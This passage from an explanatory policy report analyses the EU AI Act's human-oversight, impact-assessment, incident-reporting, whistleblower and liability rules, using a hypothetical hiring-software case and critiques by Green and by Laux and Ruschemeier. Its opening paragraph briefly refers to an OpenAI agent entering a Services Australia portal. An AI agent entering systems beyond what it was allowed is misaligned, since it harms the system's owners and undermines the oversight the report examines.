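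The legislation should require companies to notify the owner of the affected system as well as the regulator. It could require a first notice within 48 hours, as OpenAI managed in New South Wales. It could also require the company to state what it doesn't yet know and to correct its account later. The first notice could be short. On 12 August, for example, OpenAI could have told Services Australia which portal its agent had entered, when, and whom to call.

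## The EU AI Act and the assignment of oversight

While Australia is still deciding what to require of AI companies, the European Union has had a law on human oversight since 2024. The AI Act specifies what an overseer must be able to do, who must appoint her, and who must report when a system causes harm. But most of these rules don't apply yet, and the articles on oversight don't cover how much time an overseer should have.

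### Which systems the rules cover, and when

The oversight rules apply to "high-risk" systems. Some are products, or safety components of products, that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices. Others serve a sensitive purpose listed in an annex to the Act, such as hiring, education, credit scoring or public benefits. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) cites a European Commission estimate that 5 to 15 percent of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk.

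Software that scores job applicants is therefore high-risk, and a welfare model like Amsterdam's probably would be too. A self-driving car like Uber's mostly falls outside the Act. The EU approves vehicles under separate legislation, and the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that only a few of the Act's articles, none of them on oversight, apply to such products.

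In July 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk rules. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gives late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities as reasons. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and from 2 August 2028 for products. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the changes, puts these delays at 16 and 12 months respectively.

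Spain's AI supervisory agency (AESIA) has already issued its *Human oversight guideline*, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees the EU's own institutions, has published a *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025). But the harmonised standards matter most, because companies will use them to show that they comply.

### What the system must let an overseer do

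Under the European Commission's text of *Article 14*, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. A provider can build safeguards into the system, specify measures for the deployer to take, or do both. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the system must give overseers five abilities, which the recruiter with 300 applicants can illustrate:

| Ability under Article 14 | What the recruiter would need |
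|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and detect anomalies | To know that bad audio and unfamiliar accents can lower a score |
| Stay aware of automation bias | To know that she will tend to trust a score she has seen |
| Interpret the output correctly | To know what a score of 31 measures |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | To be able to shortlist the man anyway |
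| Interrupt the system safely | To be able to halt the scoring, or have a colleague halt it |

In Sterz and colleagues' terms, these abilities give an overseer epistemic access and causal power. They help much less with self-control, because knowing about automation bias doesn't keep a tired person alert. The recruiter could nominally have all five abilities and still have only 48 seconds per applicant.

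The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a street camera against a database. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. However, EU or national law can exempt police, border and asylum authorities from this requirement on the grounds that it is disproportionate, even though their mistakes can lead to an arrest or a deportation.

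### What the deployer must do

*Article 26* of the EU AI Act requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". If UnitedHealth's staff really faced dismissal for departing from a prediction, they lacked the necessary authority. Support presumably includes time, but the Act doesn't list time explicitly, as Colorado's rules do, and it leaves deployers free to organise their own resources.

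The deployer must also monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed, it must suspend use. It must also inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act, without undue delay. The duty to suspend would have fitted the situation at the Dutch benefits office, where managers kept discussing Palmen's memo while parents went without money. But the article doesn't specify how an overseer's concern should reach someone who can order the suspension.

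The deployer must also tell people when it uses a high-risk system to make or assist decisions about them. Under Article 86, anyone seriously harmed by such a decision has the right to ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The rejected warehouse manager could therefore demand an account from the company. This right is the closest the Act comes to Kiener's idea of answerability.

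Meanwhile, the EU has weakened a broader duty that already applies. Providers and deployers used to have to ensure, as best they could, that staff who worked with AI had a "sufficient level" of AI literacy, meaning the skills and knowledge to use it in an informed way. Since July 2026, they have only had to take measures to support its development, without guaranteeing that any individual reaches a particular level. According to the amending law, the old duty burdened smaller companies in particular. Overseers will still need proper training under Article 26 once the high-risk rules apply, but until then the Act requires a recruiter's employer to do much less for her.

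### Assessing the effect on people's rights

Some deployers must assess how a high-risk system may affect fundamental rights before they first use it. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 27*, they must describe how they will use the system, for how long and how often, which groups it may affect, and what harm it may do to them. They must also describe the human oversight and what they will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. They must send the results to the market surveillance authority and update the assessment when the facts change.

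The duty covers public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and deployers that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. An ordinary private employer is exempt, so the logistics company could use its hiring software without such an assessment. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act*, a journal article, argues that Article 27 sets only a minimum and that national authorities may demand closer scrutiny.

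Article 27 would have required Amsterdam to write down its plans, but not to consult welfare recipients or follow their advice. It also requires a description of the oversight, but no evidence that the oversight works.

The 2026 amendments help with a problem Amsterdam faced in testing for bias against groups it kept no data on. Article 4a now lets deployers process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct certain biases. They may do so only if other data would not be enough, and they must restrict access to the data, not share it with other parties, and delete it afterwards. The article permits these tests but doesn't require them, so a city can still avoid testing by not collecting the data.

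### Reporting serious incidents

A serious incident is one in which an AI system directly or indirectly causes death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights also count, so unlawful discrimination by hiring software could qualify without physical injury. California's SB 53, by contrast, mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks.

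A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. Under Article 73, the provider must report the incident to the authority in the country where it happened as soon as the provider establishes that the system caused or probably caused it. *EU AI Act Serious Incident Reporting*, a practical guide, puts the general deadline at 15 days after the company becomes aware of the incident. The deadline falls to 10 days for a death, and to two days for the gravest cases, such as serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a breach that harms people across several countries. A provider can send an incomplete report and add to it later, as OpenAI should have done with Services Australia. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures, according to *Article 73*, a copy of the legal text.

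These limits work well for a crash, which everyone notices, but discrimination may show only in the technician's figures. If nobody looks at those figures, the company may never become aware of an incident, and the 15 days may never begin. Article 73 also requires a report to the authority but not to the person harmed.

The Commission published draft guidance on reporting serious AI incidents in September 2025 (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). At the time, it expected the reporting duty to apply from August 2026. The duty covers only high-risk systems, so it will probably have little effect until the postponed rules for those systems apply.

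### Protection for people who report

Article 87 extends the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive to breaches of the AI Act. The directive forbids retaliation against workers who had reasonable grounds to believe their reports were true. If an employer dismisses a worker after she reports a breach, it has to prove that it had another reason.

Employers with at least 50 workers must generally have an internal reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. Palmen had no guarantee of an answer. A worker may also go straight to the competent authority, whereas De George holds that she should exhaust internal channels first. She can go public only in narrower circumstances, for example if the authority fails to act in time or the public faces imminent danger.

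The protection depends on a suspected breach of the law, and unfair treatment isn't always illegal. Because of the postponement, a company that gives its recruiter no training before December 2027 doesn't yet violate Article 26, so she may have nothing to report under the AI Act. She might still have protection if she reported a breach of data protection law, which the directive already covers.

### Who is legally liable

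The Act imposes its duties on providers and deployers. A deployer is a person or organisation that uses an AI system "under its authority", so when an employee oversees the company's software, the deployer is the company. A self-employed recruiter who used the same software for her own business would be both deployer and overseer. Regulators can fine companies that neglect their oversight duties up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for small firms, whichever is lower).

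The Act doesn't give victims a general right to compensation. The rejected man would have to rely on other law, such as the rules on discrimination, and would normally sue the company. The EU's new product liability rules, which apply to products put on the market from 9 December 2026, make manufacturers liable for defective software even if they were not at fault. These rules cover injury, damaged property and lost data, but not a lost job.

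An overseer's employer can still discipline her, and a national prosecutor could charge her if her negligence killed someone, as Vasquez was charged in Arizona. The Act makes the organisation liable for its own failings, which makes it harder, but not impossible, for a company to put all the blame on an employee.

### Assigning oversight of a hiring system

To comply with Article 26, a company has to decide who does what. Gaube and colleagues offer a template for this. The company describes the task, the AI system, its users and their organisation. It then describes the oversight in the same way and records, for each layer, how people monitor the system, assess risks, decide and intervene.

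The table applies their hiring example to the recruiter's company. They set no time limits, so the last column is an invented addition:

| Overseer | What she checks | What she can stop or change | Whom she tells | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiter | Each applicant's score, audio quality and transcription errors | Can ignore a score and assess the applicant herself | Technician and compliance officer | 18 hours for 300 applicants |
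| Technician | Error rates, fairness measures and shifts in the ratings of groups | Can stop the scoring software | Recruiter and compliance officer | Half a day before each batch of rejections |
| Compliance officer | Whether reported problems are really about fairness | Can stop the scoring software and propose a remedy | Recruiter and technician | One working day to answer each report |

The recruiter's 18-hour estimate is based on the warning tool flagging 60 of the 300 recordings. Watching each of these for ten minutes takes ten hours, and spending two minutes comparing each of the other 240 transcripts with its score takes another eight. The company gave her four hours for everything, so it should either give her more time or stop claiming that she checks every applicant.

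Filling in the template reveals other problems. The hiring manager in the example answers to a group leader for hiring quickly, but she is also supposed to slow the process down when a score looks wrong. She can't stop the software, whereas the air traffic controllers in another of the paper's examples can disable a malfunctioning system themselves. A recruiter who finds ten garbled transcripts in a row should at least be able to pause the rejections until the technician has investigated.

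Nobody in the hiring example has the job of telling the provider or the authorities. In the paper's hospital example, the clinical lead suspends the system where necessary and reports to the vendor. Since Article 26 requires external reports in some cases, the company should assign them to a named person, probably the compliance officer, and appoint a deputy to cover absences.

### When each overseer relies on the other

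Two overseers can each leave a problem to the other even when their roles are written down, as Gaube and colleagues found. For example, the recruiter might notice several bad transcripts, assess those applicants herself, and assume that the fault has shown up on the technician's dashboard. The technician might notice a small drop in the scores of non-native speakers and assume that the recruiter is correcting them by hand. The faulty software then stays in use, even though both are doing part of their job.

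Their example makes this more likely by leaving interventions to each overseer's training and discretion. A fixed trigger would help. The company could, for instance, require the technician to stop the scoring if the software gets more than one word in five wrong for over 5 percent of applicants. She could still stop it sooner, but above that level she couldn't wait for somebody else to act.

The company also needs a rule for passing problems on. A recruiter who emails the technician about a fault should remain responsible for it until the technician confirms she has taken it over. Air traffic controllers have a similar duty to ensure a safe handover to the next controller when an aircraft leaves their sector.

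### Whether required oversight excuses bad systems

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argues that people mostly can't do the oversight that such policies expect of them. The policies therefore make flawed systems look acceptable, since a person is supposedly there to catch the errors. They also shift blame to frontline staff and away from the agencies that chose the system and the companies that built it. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a similar complaint about Article 14.

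A defender of the Act can reply that it requires a sound system as well as oversight. Providers must manage risks, use suitable data and make the system accurate, and Article 14 is aimed particularly at the risks that remain after that. The Act also places its legal duties on organisations, so a company can't satisfy the regulator by blaming a careless recruiter.

This is a good answer to the charge about legal blame, but blame isn't only legal. A manager can still tell a rejected applicant, or a newspaper, that an employee reviewed the decision. It is a weaker answer to the charge of legitimising flawed systems. A provider that assumes reviewers will catch most of the remaining errors may judge a system safe enough to sell when it isn't. In the Commission's own experiment, reviewers followed a discriminatory system as often as a fair one, which suggests that this assumption can be badly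 wrong.

Another reply is that people sometimes catch errors, as the screeners in Allegheny County did when scores were too low. Removing the screeners while keeping the software would have left more children in danger. Green could accept this, because he objects to relying on oversight without evidence that it works. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether an organisation should have to show that its overseers can do the job before it relies on them.

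### Who should prevent automation bias

As far as Laux and Ruschemeier know, the Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias, and automation bias is the only one it names. They criticise how the Act divides responsibility. The provider must enable overseers to "remain aware" of the bias, but many of its causes lie with the deployer, including workload, training, the difficulty of the task and whether people have to account for their decisions. The provider controls little more than the design of the system and its instructions.

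They fear that providers will treat the duty as a requirement to display a notice. The recruiter might then see a warning not to rely too much on the scores, while her manager still expects 300 decisions in four hours. They argue that the duty should require measures that actually make over-reliance less likely.

Measures against automation bias can also make overseers too distrustful. To be safe, a provider could design a system that warns so often that its output may be wrong that overseers reject good recommendations. Those mistakes would harm the deployer and the people affected by the decisions. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the Act's focus on automation bias may reflect a choice to tolerate some human error to keep decisions in human hands. That choice is harder to defend when the people harmed by the errors, such as rejected applicants, haven't agreed to it.

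One reply is that the deployer does have duties under Article 26, which requires it to train and support overseers and to follow the provider's instructions. A provider could therefore write that nobody should review more than 15 recordings an hour, and the deployer would have to take this seriously. But few providers will volunteer such a limit, because requiring more staff time makes their product more expensive to use than a competitor's.

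Laux and Ruschemeier's own remedy avoids much of this problem. They want the harmonised standards to refer to current research on automation bias and to hold both providers and deployers accountable. If every provider had to recommend a realistic workload, none would lose business by doing so. Enforcement would remain difficult, since one wrong approval doesn't prove that the reviewer was biased. A regulator would need a record of many decisions and a way to tell which were wrong.

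### Testing oversight before relying on it

Green would instead require government agencies to justify an algorithm before adopting it. An agency would have to show that using an algorithm is appropriate for the decision at all, and that evidence supports the kind of human oversight it proposes. It would then have to publish its case and obtain approval through a democratic process.

The logistics company could run a similar test on a small scale. Suppose it takes 200 old applications that several experienced recruiters have assessed without the software. The software alone gets 40 of them wrong. Reviewers with 48 seconds per applicant correct 10 of these but overturn 8 correct results, which leaves 38 errors. Reviewers with several minutes per applicant correct 25 and overturn 5, which leaves 20. These figures are invented, but results like them would show that the hurried review barely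 reduced the errors, while the slower one halved them. The company should also test recruiters working without the software, in case they do better.

The test relies on the assessments of experienced recruiters, which are a poor standard if the recruiters share a prejudice. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that for many decisions it is difficult, perhaps impossible, to establish what the unbiased result would have been. The company can partly avoid this problem by planting errors, for example by garbling the transcript of a clear recording. It then knows that a good reviewer should ignore the score, even if nobody can say exactly how good the applicant is.

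People may also be more alert when they know someone is testing them, and a reviewer who does well in the first week may be careless by the sixth month. The company should therefore occasionally plant a few errors in ordinary work, and correct any that reviewers miss before those errors affect an applicant. It should tell reviewers that it does this, and use the results to adjust workloads before it considers punishing anyone.

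Requiring evidence in advance would delay some useful systems, and small organisations might struggle to pay for the tests. Providers could run many of the tests and share the results, although a deployer with a heavier workload would still need to run its own. The delay and expense are easier to justify for decisions about welfare, jobs or children than for minor ones.

The Act requires less than Green proposes, but the standards could bring it closer by requiring providers to test oversight under realistic workloads and publish the results. The standards couldn't replace the democratic approval he wants for public systems. Under his proposal, Amsterdam's council members would have decided whether to try Smart Check.
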